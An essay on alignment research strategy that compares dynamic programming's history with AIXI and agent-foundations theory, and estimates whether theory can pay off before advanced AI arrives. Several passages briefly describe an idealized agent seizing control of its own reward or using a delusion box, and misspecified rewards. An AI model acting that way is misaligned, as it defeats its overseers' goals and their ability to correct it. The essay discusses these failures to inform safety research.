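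His example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write its program. If the goal were a high score from an indestructible box, a limited version of AIXI would work, because each program in its mixture would only need to predict the score, by any method. But to make diamonds, the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and still recognize diamonds after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles.

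Soares saw most AI research as a search for practical solutions to problems people already knew how to solve given unlimited computing power. MIRI chose problems like the diamond problem, where he suspected a basic idea was missing.

He also compared an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe with a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon. Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and that chess moves don't. Shannon's paper, *Programming a computer for playing chess*, mentions Poe's essay and describes how a machine could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No real computer can finish that search, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, didn't attempt it. But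 Soares argues that someone who understood the problem only as well as Poe did wasn't ready to write a practical program. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the website Arbital, adds that Poe would have learned more from Shannon's simple outline than from Deep Blue's complicated code.

The example shows that an ideal solution is worth having, but not that researchers should spend years on one before trying anything practical. Shannon went straight on to programs that count pieces and look only a few moves ahead. He chose chess partly because it has precise rules and a precise goal, and given those, the ideal program is short. The diamond problem has no such definition. The ideal program also lacks a skill that real players need. When an opponent's move looks like a blunder, a good player considers what the opponent may have seen, but a program that has searched every line to the end doesn't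 need to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a similar argument in a dialogue about "rocket alignment". Its characters want to reach the Moon but don't understand orbits. One of them proposes starting with a cannonball that circles a perfectly round Earth with no air. The ball would need to travel at about 7.9 kilometres a second, and real satellites in low orbits move at nearly that speed. The simplification works because air and mountains have little effect on a satellite's path, but limits on computing may change an agent's behaviour a great deal.

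*Unbounded analysis* compares the cannonball to a problem about an agent that designs its own successor and wants it to keep the same goals. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, it can check whether it will keep them, but the agent then has to be bigger than the successor, so it could never approve a more capable one. The article advises researchers to work out what such a solution has wrongly simplified away and make that a requirement for the next attempt. Here, the agent would have to judge a successor without predicting everything it will do. The precaution is sensible, but it depends on researchers noticing the omission, because they can't run the program and watch it fail.

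Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, stays closer to reinforcement learning. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) gives its goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explains that she starts from AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory and looks for what they lack. She mostly leaves aside deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, because nobody has a good mathematical theory of why it works, but she hopes to include it once somebody does.

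None of these texts cites Bellman, Markov decision processes (MDPs) or the history of reinforcement learning as a precedent for studying ideal agents first. Soares's precedents are Alonzo Church and Alan Turing on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon on chess. He mentions MDPs only as something researchers understand better because of probability theory. *My research agenda in agent foundations* names Newton and the Church–Turing thesis. Kosoy builds on reinforcement learning theory but doesn't use its history as an argument.

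Chess is the closest thing to a shared example, since Bellman's 1965 equation for the game gives the same answers as Shannon's exhaustive search. Soares also reports that when Shane Legg finished his thesis, which built on AIXI, DeepMind's founders saw this as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. The theory may well have encouraged them, but DQN, the program that made DeepMind famous, used Watkins's Q-learning.

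### What the critics say

Richard Ngo, who had told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, gave the name "realism about rationality" to the assumption that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory. He thought intelligence was probably more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can write a short equation for momentum, but biologists have none for an organism's fitness, which depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

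One reply was that biologists do use mathematical models of fitness, and that the theory of natural selection explains a lot without a formula for every animal. Another was that engineers can build aircraft that fly faster than birds without understanding everything about birds. Ngo has since moved close to the view he was criticizing. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence from economics and politics can help with technical alignment. This is a reason to study many kinds of real agents as well as ideal ones.

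Jacob Cannell, replying to Soares in 2015, compared AI to computer graphics, where programmers have no exact answer to aim for and judge their approximations by experiment. He suggested testing the safety of AI systems while they were still about as capable as children, and keeping the safest designs. He also warned that imagining unlimited computing power could lead researchers to the wrong problems. Another reader thought the diamond problem might be an example. AIXI looks for one true model of the world, so a goal defined in terms of carbon atoms fails if that model turns out not to contain them. A real system would keep several rough models and switch between them. It would still have to connect "carbon atom" in one model to the right things in another, but people would have to solve that problem to build any capable AI.

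Soares answered with the example of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from long lists of hand-written rules. Their builders could have said that the world was too messy for anything better, but Judea Pearl and others later developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced many improvised rules with a proper theory. Cannell objected that those models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were displacing them in most of the others. The success of language models since then supports Cannell's account of how AI would advance, but it doesn't show that his tests would be enough to make a system safe.

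Alex Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that he found it hard to see how experiments could help his research. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks existing AI models don't display what he wants to understand. He compares the field to the theory of computation, much of which people worked out without experiments. An anonymous critic replied that humans and current AI models are both available for study, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about later systems. The critic added that computation may be unusually easy to formalize, and that people remember the elegant theories that proved useful and forget the rest. Another reader pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere too, and listed successes that began with pure thought, including Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded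 because scientists went on to test them.

Some people who want to align trained models also want more theory, but of a different kind. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, aims to explain how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, and to use that knowledge to control it. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* questions whether the ideal agent is the right model, because a system may be able to think without being very goal-directed. Developers now train language models to carry out long tasks, which makes them more like agents than chatbots were, but it is still hard to tell what goals they have, if any.

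### Dynamic programming and AIXI compared

| Question | Dynamic programming | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the theory? | Mostly armed forces and companies with decisions to make | Researchers interested in intelligence |
| Could people solve small cases exactly? | Yes, by hand or on early computers | Only by replacing the mixture with a short list of worlds |
| What did the theory idealize away? | Unknown probabilities and doubt about the goal | Limits on computing, the agent's place in its world and doubt about the goal |
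| Could users measure the error? | Yes, even before they knew the answer | Only in special cases |
| What did later builders take? | Vocabulary, algorithms and some guarantees | Vocabulary, warnings and a few experimental programs |

Clients provided real data and a way to find out whether dynamic programming worked. Sears, for example, could compare its sales with Howard's predictions. Hutter had no such client, and agent-foundations researchers mostly choose their own problems. Many people now want a method for aligning AI, including the companies that build it. But they can't supply a precise objective and a way to check whether a policy achieves it, both of which Sears supplied.

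Anyone can solve the two-state repair problem by hand, and a vacuum-tube computer could handle Howard's 50 states, but nobody can compute the best policy for AIXI's full mixture of possible worlds. A short list of worlds makes the calculation possible, but it can still be enormous if there are traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo. Kosoy's agenda includes the problem that traps make the best policy intractable even for a small number of simple MDPs. An agent that faces no traps can try things and lose only a little reward while it learns, but one that does may have to plan for every combination of worlds it might not yet have ruled out. Twenty possible worlds have about a million combinations, and 100 have about $10^{30}$. This matters for alignment because the mistakes that worry people most are permanent.

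Bellman idealized knowledge and Hutter idealized computing power, but both assumed that someone had already expressed the goal as a reward. Alignment researchers find expressing the goal the hardest part. Soares acknowledges that a reward signal avoids the diamond problem, because programmers can mark the reward in the system's model by hand and tell the system to increase it. AIXI is therefore an ideal theory of getting reward, not of alignment. Nobody yet has a theory that solves problems like the diamond one, which would be the proper counterpart to dynamic programming.

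After any sweep of value iteration, the user can calculate a limit on the error. If the sweep changes no value by more than $d$, every value is within $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$ of the correct one. In the repair problem, the fourth sweep changed the values by at most 4.29, so none could be wrong by more than $9 \times 4.29 \approx 38.6$. The largest error was 37.8. AIXI's values, by contrast, are uncomputable, so a designer usually can't calculate how far a program falls short of them.

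Some recent theory does better by setting limits on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. If regret after $T$ steps is at most $10\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step is at most 1 over the first 100 steps and 0.1 over the first 10,000. A paper that Kosoy co-wrote extends such limits to models that give a range of probabilities for each decision instead of exact figures. But regret measures only lost reward, so an agent with the wrong reward could have very low regret and still do harm.

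Even in alignment, practical research has drawn more on the tradition Bellman started than on AIXI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the problem into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent to maximize it. Three of its authors, Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, had worked on the theory of AIXI. That work may have helped them see how a reward could go wrong, but their practical plan uses the standard framework from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook.

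Even a close match would be weak evidence, because dynamic programming is a single success chosen in hindsight.

### The theory explained something that already worked

Watkins looked for a theory because he wanted to know why the pole-balancing program worked. If researchers should follow his example, they should study the systems that work now. The modern equivalent of his question is why trained networks behave as they do, which is closer to what UK AISI wants to know than to the diamond problem.

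The best reply is that Watkins found an explanation in existing work only because Bellman had already developed dynamic programming for other purposes. That theory also led Watkins to Q-learning. A theory of ideal agents could likewise be available when someone needs it, which is a good reason for some people to work on one now. But this doesn't justify making everyone else wait, since the pole-balancer was built before there was a theory of it.

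Soares also argues for putting theory first because testing may not reveal a dangerous flaw. He describes a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs worked by picking up radio signals from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated circuit board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate the radio signals. A hidden flaw in a pole-balancer does little harm, but one in a very capable system might do a great deal before anyone could correct it. But this argument depends on how dangerous AI is, and Bellman's history has no bearing on it.

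### Guarantees were what transferred worst

Alignment researchers most want guarantees about large systems, which reinforcement learning had the least success carrying over from dynamic programming. Tesauro didn't need a proof that TD-Gammon would learn, because a bad backgammon program would only have wasted time. Someone who has to be confident in a powerful system before switching it on needs stronger assurance than Tesauro had.

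One answer is that a theory can prevent mistakes by giving people an exact vocabulary, even if it doesn't guarantee success. *Unbounded analysis* calls AIXI a watershed for alignment theory because Hutter defined it completely. When someone pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018) sorts the causes of misalignment, such as badly specified rewards and delusion boxes, and suggests remedies for each type. A designer who can tell these causes apart is less likely to fix the wrong one. But the same vocabulary can also create mistakes of framing, since it encouraged people to assume that any system trained with reward must want reward.

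A better answer is that impossibility results apply to weaker agents too. If no agent can solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, no neural network can solve it either. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, the agent must make one irreversible choice with no information about which option is right, so greater intelligence doesn't help. Designers of any system therefore have to provide the information or make the choice reversible. But this reasoning works only if the result covers every possible agent. The argument that AIXI would use a delusion box covers only agents that plan for reward as AIXI does, and the network that ran past the coin didn't plan that way.

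Reinforcement learning already has negative results of a more modest kind. Baird's seven-state example showed that value estimates could grow without limit in a large system like DQN, but not how often this would happen. Similarly, developers could use a proof that some alignment method can fail to decide what to test for, but passing those tests wouldn't show that a system was safe.

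## How long did the theory take to pay off, and can alignment wait that long?

Dynamic programming took between two and 58 years to prove useful, depending on which start and end dates one chooses. The wait most often compared with alignment, from Bellman's paper on Markov decision processes to Watkins's thesis, was 32 years. If a theory of ideal agents took that long from now, it would arrive later than most forecasters in 2026 expect very capable AI.

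### Measuring the lag

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman's first work on multistage decisions (1949) | Howard's thesis, which followed his work for Sears (1958) | 9 |
| Bellman's "A Markovian Decision Process" (1957) | Werbos's proposal for machines that learn to solve the equation (1968) | 11 |
| The same paper | Watkins's thesis (1989) | 32 |
| The same paper | TD-Gammon (1992) | 35 |
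| The same paper | The deep Q-network in *Nature* (2015) | 58 |
| The pole-balancing program (1983) | Watkins's thesis | 6 |
| Watkins's question about why that program worked (1987) | Watkins's thesis | 2 |

Operations research got results quickly because Bellman had built the theory for decisions that companies and armed forces already faced. The longest lags are less informative than they look. Tesauro could plausibly have built TD-Gammon without Bellman, and Q-learning already existed for the last 26 years of the deep Q-network's 58-year lag, so the delay in those years was due to something other than missing theory.

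Estimates of the lag that start in 1957 start from a theory that was already usable. Bellman had his equation by then, but it took time for someone to see that it applied to learning. Alignment researchers don't yet have a counterpart to that equation for goals like the one in the diamond problem. One could count from Hutter's 2000 paper on AIXI, and a 32-year lag would then end in 2032. But AIXI is a theory of getting reward, so that paper may be the wrong starting point.

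### Why it took so long

Slow computers can't account for the first 32 years of the delay. A Q-learning table for Michie and Chambers's pole-balancing task of 1968 would have 450 entries, one for each push in each box, and each update takes a few additions and multiplications. Samuel's checkers program already stored far more positions than that by 1959. A computer of the 1960s could therefore have run Q-learning on this task two decades before Watkins thought of it. Computing power explains much more of the delay after 1989, because learning Atari games from the screen took a large neural network and millions of images.

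The separation between research communities did more harm. Few learning researchers saw Werbos's papers, and Watkins had to find Bellman's method for himself. Still, Minsky and Bellman each knew of both dynamic programming and Samuel's program in the 1960s, and neither connected the two.

A third possible cause is that few people wanted to explain how trial-and-error learning worked, since hardly anyone studied it in the 1960s and 1970s. Samuel already had a learning algorithm in need of a theory in the 1950s, and he saw that its logic was awkward. Once Barto, Sutton and Anderson had a small program that clearly worked, the explanation took six years. Lack of interest was probably the main cause of the first delay, though one case isn't enough to separate its effect cleanly from those of the other causes.

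None of the three causes is as strong today. Computers are fast, theorists and developers read each other's work, and there are plenty of puzzling systems to explain. Researchers might therefore apply a good theory of alignment much sooner than they applied Bellman's in machine learning, but we can't infer from this how long it will take to find such a theory.

### An illustration

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of a payoff is the same every year, so that having waited a long time brings it no closer. If the median wait is $m$ years, the chance of a payoff within $t$ years is

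$$P(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

If theory takes a median of 30 years to produce practical results, the chance that it does so is about 11% within 5 years and 21% within 10. If the median is 10 years, those chances are about 29% and 50%.

The 30-year figure comes from one theory that people remember because it succeeded. Many theories never pay off. If a theory has only an even chance of ever paying off, all these percentages halve.

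The formula also treats the wait as one step, but alignment needs two: someone has to find the theory, and then someone has to put it to use. If each step has a median of 10 years and the second can't begin until the first ends, the chance of finishing both is

$$P(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/10}\Bigl(1 + \tfrac{t\,\ln 2}{10}\Bigr)$$

This comes to about 5% within 5 years and 15% within 10. Having to take the steps in order matters most when time is short, because both steps would have to go unusually fast.

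### Forecasts of advanced AI

Estimates of how much time there is depend on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), under which a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The experts' figures therefore imply an unconditional chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%). The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially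 underestimating progress.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AI sooner, but they are forecasting easier milestones. In late July 2026, they forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028. This milestone requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn a difficult Atari game. They forecast the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car, for October 2032.

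The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly reasons from trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. To predict from this trend when a system will count as general, forecasters must decide how long a task it has to complete and assume that the trend will hold until then.

Applied to these dates, the illustration gives the following chances that a theory has paid off in time, counting from the end of 2026:

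| Forecast | Years left (rounded) | Median wait 30 years | Median wait 10 years | Two steps of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (2028) | 2 | 5% | 13% | 1% |
| Metaculus, first general AI system (2032) | 6 | 13% | 34% | 7% |
| Expert panel, AGI if before 2100 (2050) | 24 | 43% | 81% | 50% |

None of these dates is a real deadline, because a system could be dangerous before it can assemble a model car, and a theory could still be useful after AGI arrives if the first AGI systems are controllable. But whether AGI arrives in 2032 or 2050 affects the chance that a theory pays off in time more than whether the median wait is 10 or 30 years. Someone's view of whether there is time for theory will therefore depend mostly on their view of AI progress, and the history of dynamic programming offers no evidence about that.

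### How theorists have responded

MIRI decided that there probably wasn't enough time, and announced a change of strategy in January 2024. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development. It made public communication and policy its top priority. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier research.

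A member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that some alignment work was continuing, "though much less than before". MIRI also didn't conclude that theory was useless. It wanted a halt long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward, which in the illustration means increasing $t$ and leaving $m$ unchanged. With a median wait of 30 years, a halt that turned 10 years into 30 would raise the chance of useful results from 21% to 50%. The difficulty is that governments have to agree to it.

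Other theorists have carried on. Kosoy still thinks a mathematical theory of agents is needed, and Altair expects little help from experiments on current models. Even a small chance of success can justify the work of a few dozen people if a great deal depends on success and others are trying different approaches. The table gives little support for having everyone wait for the theory, but it doesn't show that nobody should work on the theory.

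Public money has gone mainly to theory that could be used sooner. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research grants, and its priorities included learning theory and computational complexity. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to build a mathematical model of a particular setting, such as an electricity grid, and prove that an AI system's actions there would stay within agreed limits. This is closer to Bellman's and Howard's work for clients with a specific problem than to MIRI's work on the diamond problem.

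### Proofs by the hundred

The wait might also be shorter if AI systems did the mathematics, which they became much better at during 2026. In September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had shown that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

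On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given a model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

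Many of these results still need checking. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, says that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the ones without Lean proofs.

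OpenAI announced more results on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It withheld that 1,147-page proof while five physicists considered it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

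The best-verified result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

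There is now much less reason to doubt that AI could produce the mathematics for a theory of agents. Proofs in this field are often shorter than the ones AI has already produced, and they can show that a definition is bad. Leike and Hutter, for example, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality is useless as a definition of an ideal agent. If AI can find a proof like that in an afternoon, theorists can discard bad definitions sooner.

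### Definitions

Mathematicians object that proving theorems is often not the slow part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew to be true as soon as he thought of it. It was easy to state exactly and would be straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. He never wrote out the hundreds of pages of details, though a machine might now write them for him. He adds that research isn't always like this.

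The history of Q-learning supports him. Watkins's main step was to define the value of an action, and the full convergence proofs followed over the next five years. A machine that could prove any theorem on request would have saved some of that time, but none of the 32 years before the thesis, because nobody had yet formulated the question.

The two communities could certify the Riemann proof in a day because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. They checked that the code compiled, that it proved the intended statement, and that independent programs accepted the proof. Mathlib has no entry defining "this system does what people want". Until somebody writes a trustworthy one, no program can check a proof that a system meets it.

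Formal checking can also miss a gap between the formal statement and what people think it means. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, so the mismatch probably caused only confusion. In alignment, people might switch on a powerful system because they believed a written argument that the formal proof hadn't checked.

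Understanding a result also takes longer than proving it. Mathematicians told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that nobody yet fully understood the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This matters because the part of dynamic programming that reinforcement learning used most was its vocabulary, which is useful only to people who understand it.

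How much AI shortens the wait therefore depends on how much of the work is proving. In the illustration with a median of 30 years, if AI made proofs instant and changed nothing else, the effect would depend on proving's share of the work. If that share is one third, the median falls to 20 years, and the chance of a payoff within 10 years rises from 21% to 29%. If it is two thirds, the median falls to 10 years and the chance rises to 50%. For a problem like the diamond one, where nobody has a satisfactory statement to prove, one third seems more realistic.

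AI systems may also learn to choose the questions. In June 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that the models "don't have broader agendas" (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician's commentary for CNA, argues that current AI would probably not have come up with compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build a picture from far fewer measurements, by itself, because that meant asking the right questions. But after the October release, several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of its own problems, because the problems were so specialized or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

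Posing a new problem in established terms is easier than inventing the terms, but AI may eventually do that too. If a future system proposes a definition of an aligned agent, people will have to decide whether it captures what they want, which Lean can't check. They might also have to decide before they have any theory for judging whether to trust the system.
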